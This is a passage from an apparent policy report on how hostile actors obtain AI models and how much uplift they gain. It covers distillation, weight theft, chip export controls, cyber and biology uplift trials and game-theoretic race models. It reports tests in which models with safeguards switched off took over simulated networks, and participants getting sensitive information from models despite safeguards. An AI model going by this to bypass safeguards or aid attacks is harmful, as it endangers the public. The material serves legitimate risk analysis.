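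Governments have mostly not restricted access to open-weight models. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla notes that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have made little difference to a hostile user that year, because the best open-weight model was Chinese.

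A ban would also hurt defenders. The Next Web reports that the model-sharing website Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Instead of a ban, Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, developers might limit its release or withhold it. Hadley also wants companies that host other people's models to check customers who run altered ones on a large scale.

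### Training on another model's outputs

Others can copy some of a model's abilities even if its developer keeps the weights secret. In a method called distillation, they send the model many questions, collect its answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, for example, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Doing this with a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

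McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories distilled American models. OpenAI made this accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter chip controls on China. It could see the traffic on its own service but not how the three companies used Claude's answers.

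Sixteen million exchanges contain little text compared with what a model is ordinarily trained on. If each contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Copied answers therefore can't replace ordinary training. They are more useful for teaching a model that already knows a great deal how to reason through a problem or use software, skills the copier would otherwise need expensive experiments to develop. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

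Distillation suits a state or company that already has a good model, chips and engineers. A small skilled team could do it on a modest scale with an open-weight model. A violent movement has little reason to distill a model, because it can usually use the stronger model directly or download one that is good enough. But a distilled model need not refuse the requests that the original refuses, because whoever trains it chooses which answers to train on.

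To make a model's answers harder to copy, developers can limit the number of questions from each account, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers who ask a lot of questions. Releasing the model to fewer people is more effective because people without access can't collect its answers.

### Stealing the weights

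A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model without the screening and monitoring on the developer's servers. The model might even be one the developer considers too dangerous to release. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model would fit on a single hard drive, although running the model would still take dozens of chips.

The hard part of stealing an AI model is getting to the files that contain its weights, which requires breaking into a company that expects such attempts or recruiting someone who works there. Intelligence services have long experience with both. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation listed 38 ways attackers might reach model weights, and judged that AI companies could not yet protect the weights from the most capable states.

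Public evidence of theft mostly concerns secrets other than AI models themselves. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The documents would help someone build a data centre, but not run Google's models.

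The best-known leaks of model weights began with people who already had permission to use them, so no one had to break into a frontier developer. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's early models.

The shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that theft of model weights is rare. A company might not notice that someone had copied its files, or might tell only its government. State hackers already steal related technology, and in one operation they took software for a drone's vision system. North Korea's hackers may have the skill to steal weights too, though the country would struggle to run the largest models for many users.

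Developers can make models harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people access them and limiting how fast data can leave their systems. Withholding a release does much less to prevent theft than to prevent misuse of hosted models, because a finished model can be stolen even if it is kept private. Choosing not to train a model removes the risk that it will be stolen.

### Training a frontier model

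Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, the electricity to run them and engineers who can keep the chips working together for months. Developers rarely disclose what they spend, but Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train some models, which gives a rough idea of the cost. The table below assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

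| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,900 | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 | $90 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 160,000 | $700 million |

Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The rental costs also leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. The newest models are harder to price because Epoch AI's May 2026 data include no estimates for that spring's leading models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, so a frontier model in late 2026 may well cost more.

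Matching an older frontier model is much cheaper. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, close to GPT-5's 150, using about an eleventh of the computation, and came out less than six months later. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, benefited from better methods and perhaps from copying. North Korea, whose hackers probably stole $2 billion in 2025, could afford $8 million. But it would also need the chips and the engineers, and its model would be no better than one it could download for free. A smaller state therefore has little reason to train a large general model unless it distrusts other developers' models.

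Export controls on chips mainly target this route. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have since trained competitive models with surprisingly little computation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max each took less computation to train than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

A shortage of chips may not be the only explanation. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, used slightly less computation than Kimi K2.5, although OpenAI had far more available. Some developers may therefore have chosen to build models that use less computation. The controls have not kept China far behind, but they may have stopped it from catching up completely. Nobody can check this without knowing what Chinese laboratories would have done with more chips.

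McFaul and Bresnick argue that the controls also slow the Chinese military, because it uses models that commercial laboratories trained, often on American-designed chips. They found hundreds of military requests for such chips between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a military research laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. At the speed assumed above, sixteen chips would take almost 29 years to train Kimi K2.5, but the laboratory wanted them for research with existing, smaller models.

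Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military can't rely on American chips because of security concerns. Many of the requests do require Chinese technology, but they also show that some units still want American chips. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not show how widely the military uses those chips.

The controls have several gaps. In July 2024 a Chinese military unit sought computing time from a supplier that could provide restricted American chips, which would have let it use the chips without buying them. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese companies are also turning to domestic suppliers, and that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

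Chip controls have little direct effect on violent movements, which can use a chatbot or download a small model without restricted hardware. The controls could affect them indirectly by slowing the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open-weight models.

### Routes by type of actor

Public evidence is strongest for the use of hosted and open-weight models. The entries on theft are judgements based on what each kind of actor has done elsewhere.

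| Route | Rival great power | Smaller state under sanctions | Organised armed group | Lone attacker | Main restraint or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a hosted model | Easy, but the developer can see it | Easy with false or foreign accounts | Easy with one connected operator | Easy | Limited release, safeguards, closing accounts |
| Download an open-weight model | Easy at any size | Easy, though the largest models need scarce chips | Small models easily; large ones through a paid service | Small models easily; large ones through a paid service | Not publishing weights, leaving dangerous material out of training |
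| Train on another model's outputs | Feasible on a large scale | Feasible on a small scale | Unlikely without skilled members | Unlikely, and seldom worth the effort | Limited release, limits on accounts |
| Steal weights | Feasible for intelligence services | Possible for skilled hackers | Very unlikely without an insider | Very unlikely unless an insider | Security, or not training the model |
| Train a frontier model | Feasible for China, with limits on chips | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach | Chip export controls, agreed limits on training |

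## How much destructive ability AI adds

AI makes a hostile actor more dangerous only if it leads to harm that the actor would not otherwise have done. A chatbot does not make an attack more likely by correctly describing a dangerous procedure to someone who could have read about it in a library, or to someone who will never manage to carry it out.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other means available. If the chance is *p*₁ with AI and *p*₀ without it, uplift can be expressed as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. The same ratio can correspond to very different increases. Tripling a chance of 1 in 10,000 adds 2 in 10,000, while tripling a chance of 10 percent adds 20 percentage points.

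The best way to measure how much destructive ability AI adds is a controlled trial, in which researchers give AI to randomly chosen participants and compare them with the rest. Checking whether a chatbot answers correctly isn't enough, because the user might have found the answer without AI, or might not understand it or act on it successfully.

The result depends on what the "other means" are. In 2023 the main alternative to a chatbot was a search engine, but by late 2026 the alternatives also included open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been downloaded. A new model might help an attacker much more than a search engine would, but very little more than an open-weight model released a year earlier. Only the comparison with the open-weight model shows what withholding the new model would prevent.

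Most attacks also involve several steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose a person has a 20 percent chance of working out what to do, a 5 percent chance of then doing the practical work correctly, and a 10 percent chance of getting the materials and finishing without being caught. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

If AI raises the first chance to 80 percent and doesn't change the others, the result is 0.004, or 1 in 250. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could quadruple the danger from one person even though that person would still very likely fail. Better advice can raise the first chance to 100 percent at most. After that, AI can increase the danger only by helping with the other steps.

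### Taking over a company network

Hacking is the kind of attack AI comes closest to carrying out from start to finish, because nearly all the work happens on computers. AISI measures this by building simulated company networks and telling a model to take them over.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network was small and weakly defended, and gaining control of it required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network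 in six of ten attempts and a second network in three of ten.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. The designers had planted a weakness in the earlier networks for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, which also followed many practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed.

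| Results published | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

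*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per takeover, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

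GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on this network. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so Astra's true rate here is probably higher than that. Each attempt cost $168, so an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 59.

The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours and shut it down. The head start matters less when comparing the models with one another. If GPT-5.6 Sol had it too and still failed every time, the error can't explain why its successors did so much better.

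Tests on other systems also found a large jump. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 percent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15 percent). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability. It rates both Astra models "Critical", a level that includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

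None of these tests directly measures uplift, because none compares people who have the model with people who don't. But a beginner has almost no chance of taking over a well-defended network alone, so if the model can do it without help, nearly all of its success counts as uplift. An experienced hacking team might have got in anyway, so the model would mostly save it time and money.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

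A hacker who wants to use an unknown software flaw has to find it and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on how well Claude Mythos Preview does both, after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities.

The evidence on writing exploits supported Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

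The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million worth of model use, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools.

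Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves people a lot of checking. This suggests that hostile actors could already do much of the searching with cheaper models, and would have gained more from Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than from its ability to find flaws.

### Whether hackers or defenders benefit more

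Defenders can use the same models, and in 2026 they repaired software at a record rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into organisations one at a time. In the long run this may favour defenders who keep their software up to date, but hospitals and small firms that install updates months late get much less protection.

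Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that AI currently helps cyber attackers more than defenders. An attacker's software can detect at once whether a break-in worked, and such clear feedback suits automation. Defenders often can't tell whether a protective measure has worked, and a faulty one may shut down the service it was meant to protect. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that somebody therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it. Better models alone won't remove the resulting delay, because part of it comes from how organisations assign responsibility.

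Real attacks have grown more slowly than one might expect from the test results. In early November 2026, officials had not seen a rise in attacks to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because hackers who used to work by hand may have switched to AI without carrying out more attacks in total.

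The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The software was fast and thorough but easy to detect.

At least some of the rise therefore came from models well behind the Astra models. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones at hacking by four to seven months. If that continues, anyone will be able, in the first half of 2027, to download a model as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. Organisations have until then to fix security weaknesses they have tolerated for years.

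### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology requires hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a kind used in gene therapy.

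The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content.

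AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). Because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

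There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

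The models gave good step-by-step instructions but were often wrong about genetic sequences and which materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the last week, people with AI found it less helpful than they had at the start, while people without it were more convinced it would have helped them.

### Beginners at a screen

AI helped beginners much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training difficult written questions and programming problems related to biological risks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval: 2.6 to 6.9).

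Beginners with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. The comparison may overstate how well the beginners did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online, and the researchers ended one set early to limit the effect on the results. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

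In many cases, the models alone scored higher than the beginners using them. The beginners asked the wrong questions, or rejected good answers because they could not judge them. Uplift could therefore grow without new models if people get better at using existing ones.

The two trials used models of about the same age, so their results differ mostly because of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured something like the first chance in the earlier example, the chance of working out what to do. Hong and colleagues measured the first and second together, since their participants also had to do the work. Neither measured the third, because the laboratory supplied the materials and nobody was trying to catch the participants.

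By December 2026 the models in both trials were more than a year old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles in the laboratory. They can't give a beginner manual skill, but they might coach one while watching through a camera. In the laboratory trial, 60 percent of the AI group had already uploaded images for the models to examine.

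### What developers and experts estimate

Developers tend to report more uplift than the laboratory trial found. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. In its own trials with beginners, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire such weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

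Amodei's estimate does not clearly contradict the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues could not rule out a doubling, though a tripling falls just outside their range. Their participants also did practical work, while a trial of planning measures something closer to the written tests. Outsiders can't settle the matter because developers, to avoid helping attackers, publish few details of these trials. A high estimate also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

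The larger gap is the starting success rate, which no trial can measure because that would mean asking people to make a weapon. In the earlier invented example, one attempt a year with a 1 percent success rate gave about a 10 percent chance of at least one successful attack in ten years. Doubling the success rate would raise that chance to 18 percent, and tripling it to 26 percent. But if the success rate started at 1 in 10,000, tripling it would raise the ten-year chance only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

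Trials of beginners are also weak evidence of how much AI would help trained biologists. Experts need less help, but they could still learn from a leading model, since one outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on practical problems in their own specialities. Experts also have the practical skill to use what they learn. Good advice on bacteria might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, a virologist by training, more than it would help an undergraduate.

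*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10 percent, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean, among other things, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion and killed nobody as far as anyone knows, so a larger attack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anywhere near a million people. The estimates are also beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and most of the experts specialised in AI, not weapons.

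### What still stands in the way of a biological attack

Someone with excellent advice would still have to obtain suitable materials, and some suppliers check their customers and orders. The work takes practice, and mistakes may ruin it or infect the person doing it. The finished product may be harmless without its maker realising, as Aum's was. Making enough of it and spreading it are separate problems. This takes months, during which a neighbour, a supplier or a nervous accomplice might go to the police.

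AI helps with some of these obstacles more than others. It can help someone organise a long project and suggest why an experiment failed, the kind of patient technical support that worries Amodei. But it can't make a supplier deliver, and a group that uses a hosted model leaves a record with the developer.

A biological attack is harder to stop once an outbreak begins. Until then, the attacker has to succeed at every step, and defenders need to stop only one. Afterwards, a contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop treatments and reach millions of people. In 2020, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorise one for general use in the United States until December. AI can do little to shorten a design stage that already takes days, but it may do more to speed up trials and manufacturing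 and to spot unusual outbreaks early.

AI will therefore probably help defenders most before an attack, for example by screening orders for genetic material. This screening works only if every supplier does it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

### Bombs, raids and drones

AI mainly shortens the preparation for attacks with guns and explosives, which helps an impatient person more than a careful group. It shortened preparation for the American investigators who tested four chatbots in 2026.

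An attacker with a plan still needs materials, a working device and steady nerves. Practice can be deadly even with AI, as it was for ISWAP's motorcyclists. Police also catch many plotters through informants or because the plotters talked to friends, and a better plan would not prevent that.

Drones gain more from AI, because software can replace some of the pilot's skill and keep a drone on target after an enemy jams its radio link. But both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect, so for a single drone AI may add only modestly to what a cable already offers. AI adds much more when one person wants to control dozens of drones.

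The need for planning and secrecy also limits drone attacks. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine's security service smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to hit bombers at airfields. A violent movement would find that kind of smuggling much harder than getting the software.

Armies at the front defend against drones with nets, guns, jammers and interceptor drones, and AI helps them detect and track incoming attacks. A football stadium or a power station may have none of these defences. Jamming has been one of the cheapest, but it works less well against autonomous drones, so civilian sites would need more expensive protection. An attacker can choose among thousands of such sites, and a government can't equip them all.

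### Novices, groups and states

AI helps novices most in hacking, where it can supply nearly all the skill. In biology it gives them a lot of knowledge but, based on evidence from mid-2025, not much ability to use it. An organised group may already have money, a place to work and members with some training. If such a group lacks expert advice, AI could raise its chance of success more than a novice's.

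If AI tripled everyone's chance of carrying out a destructive attack, a novice whose chance rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would still be almost certain to fail, while a capable group whose chance rose from 10 to 30 percent would become a serious threat. But if 1,000 such novices all tried, there would be two more successful attacks on average than without AI, the same increase as from ten such groups. Whether novices or capable groups add more to the danger depends on how many of each want to carry out such an attack, and those numbers are very uncertain.

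States gain the least from AI in any one attack, because they can already hire experts. AI mainly helps them act at greater volume, by letting the same staff watch more people, search more networks and steer more drones. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much. Greater volume matters a great deal for spying and sabotage, but less for mass killing, which nuclear-armed states have been able to do for decades without AI.

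## The case that rivals make restraint dangerous

People who argue that restraint is dangerous mostly worry about AI so capable that the first country to have it could overpower all the others, a more drastic threat than faster spying and sabotage. The rival they have in mind is a state, and nearly always China.

### A decisive lead and rivals who keep going

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about the coming decade of AI. He wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this line and then argues against him.

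The dominance would come from speed, because AI that does AI research well would help build a better successor, which would do the research faster still. A lead of a few months might then grow into one worth decades of ordinary progress. A country that far ahead might find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes these fears, and also reports the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

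In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is so valuable and nobody can make them stop. He also thought that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast.

Restraint might also leave AI development to less careful people. The developers who worry most about safety are the most willing to stop. If they do, their customers, researchers and chips will go to developers who worry less. The technology then arrives slightly later, and its builders take fewer precautions.

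*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes the argument for racing, but first lists four assumptions it depends on: very capable AI is feasible soon, controlling it would bring a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or likely to race. If each assumption were 70 percent likely and independent of the others, there would be a 24 percent chance that all four hold. But few governments would ignore a 24 percent chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage over them.

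American politicians usually make this argument more briefly. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. That is a weaker demand than Aschenbrenner's, because it would permit any rule that only narrowed the American lead, and arguably even one that let China draw level.

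### Spending a lead on caution

Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would also help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. Drexler wanted a lead for the same purpose in 1986. A country that is a year ahead can stop for three months to study an alarming test result, which it may not dare to do if it is level with its rival.

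In January, Amodei proposed slowing authoritarian countries' AI development for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make them. Democracies could use the extra time to build AI more carefully, and a common legal framework would restrain competition between their companies.

By June Amodei had a fuller plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses with, for example, ten million working on military strategy and ten million on making drones. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, share the economic benefits, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Other countries could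 join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. China could in principle join, but its government would have to give up some of its existing surveillance.

The three-year figure is a problem for the plan because China's best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the best commercially available American models, despite American controls on chip sales. If a lead of a few months is enough for dominance, the democracies have very little time for caution, but if dominance takes a three-year lead, nobody is close to it and losing a few months would do limited harm.

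Chips could matter more than this comparison suggests. Amodei's geniuses would all be copies of a model, and every copy needs chips to run, so a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips would have a tenth as many. Amodei also credits the controls with much of the overall American lead, although his company competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back.

### A model of the race

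Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to model the fear that careful developers lose to careless ones. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

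Two numbers, *μ* and *e*, set the conditions of the race. Each team's skill varies at random between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is small, a team gains more from cutting corners than from being skilled. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

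The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would gain by changing alone. Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

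*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, in a race with *μ* = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from no skill to the maximum.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
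|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about their skill and progress all make disaster more likely here. A team that knows it has little skill cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Spying on a rival's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

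These results have exceptions. When enmity is low, the race can be safer if everyone knows every team's skill than if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because an unskilled team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

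This model can support either side. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and no information about skill, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one drops out, the other no longer needs to skimp on safety, and the chance falls to zero. But the team that dropped out regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, and it has given up a 25 percent chance of winning safely. Racing makes sense for it only because it sees its rival that way. The model also assumes that only competition makes teams careless. If a rival would be careless even without competition, dropping out reduces the risk less.

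Armstrong and colleagues left out cases in which a disaster is much worse than anything a team could gain by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a model of two states that either pause or race. Both states pause if both think a disaster would be bad enough, and both race if neither does. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to, or the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level and the winner takes everything.

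Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They chose this figure by judgement, after looking at surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Two of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, pausing can serve a state's own interests, but only if governments believe in the danger. Much of their evidence that this belief is spreading comes from scientists' statements and American polls, which reveal little about what the Chinese government believes.

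### When holding back alone pays

A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on for a country that does not know what its rival will do. Count every loss as a fraction of the worst catastrophe, such as human extinction. If the country goes ahead, its expected loss is *d*, the chance that its own AI causes the catastrophe. If it holds back, the rival does the same with probability *c*, and both are safe. If the rival does not reciprocate, it builds the AI first with probability *r*. The rival's AI then causes the catastrophe with probability *d′*, or it works and the rival becomes dominant, which counts as a loss of *h*. Holding back alone pays if

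*d* > (1 − *c*) × *r* × [*d′* + (1 − *d′*) × *h*].

Suppose the country's own AI has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, the rival's AI has a 15 percent chance, *r* is 0.8, and the rival's dominance would be a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. The part in square brackets is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the rival is certain not to reciprocate, the right side is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256, which is more than 0.10, so the country should go ahead. The right side falls below 0.10 once the chance of reciprocation exceeds about 61 percent.

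These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them.

| Change to the example | Chance of reciprocation above which holding back pays |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Rival's dominance does no harm (*h* = 0) | 17% |
| Rival's dominance is as bad as the catastrophe (*h* = 1) | 88% |
| Rival is much less likely to get there first (*r* = 0.4) | 22% |
| Own AI is as dangerous as the rival's (*d* = 0.15) | 41% |
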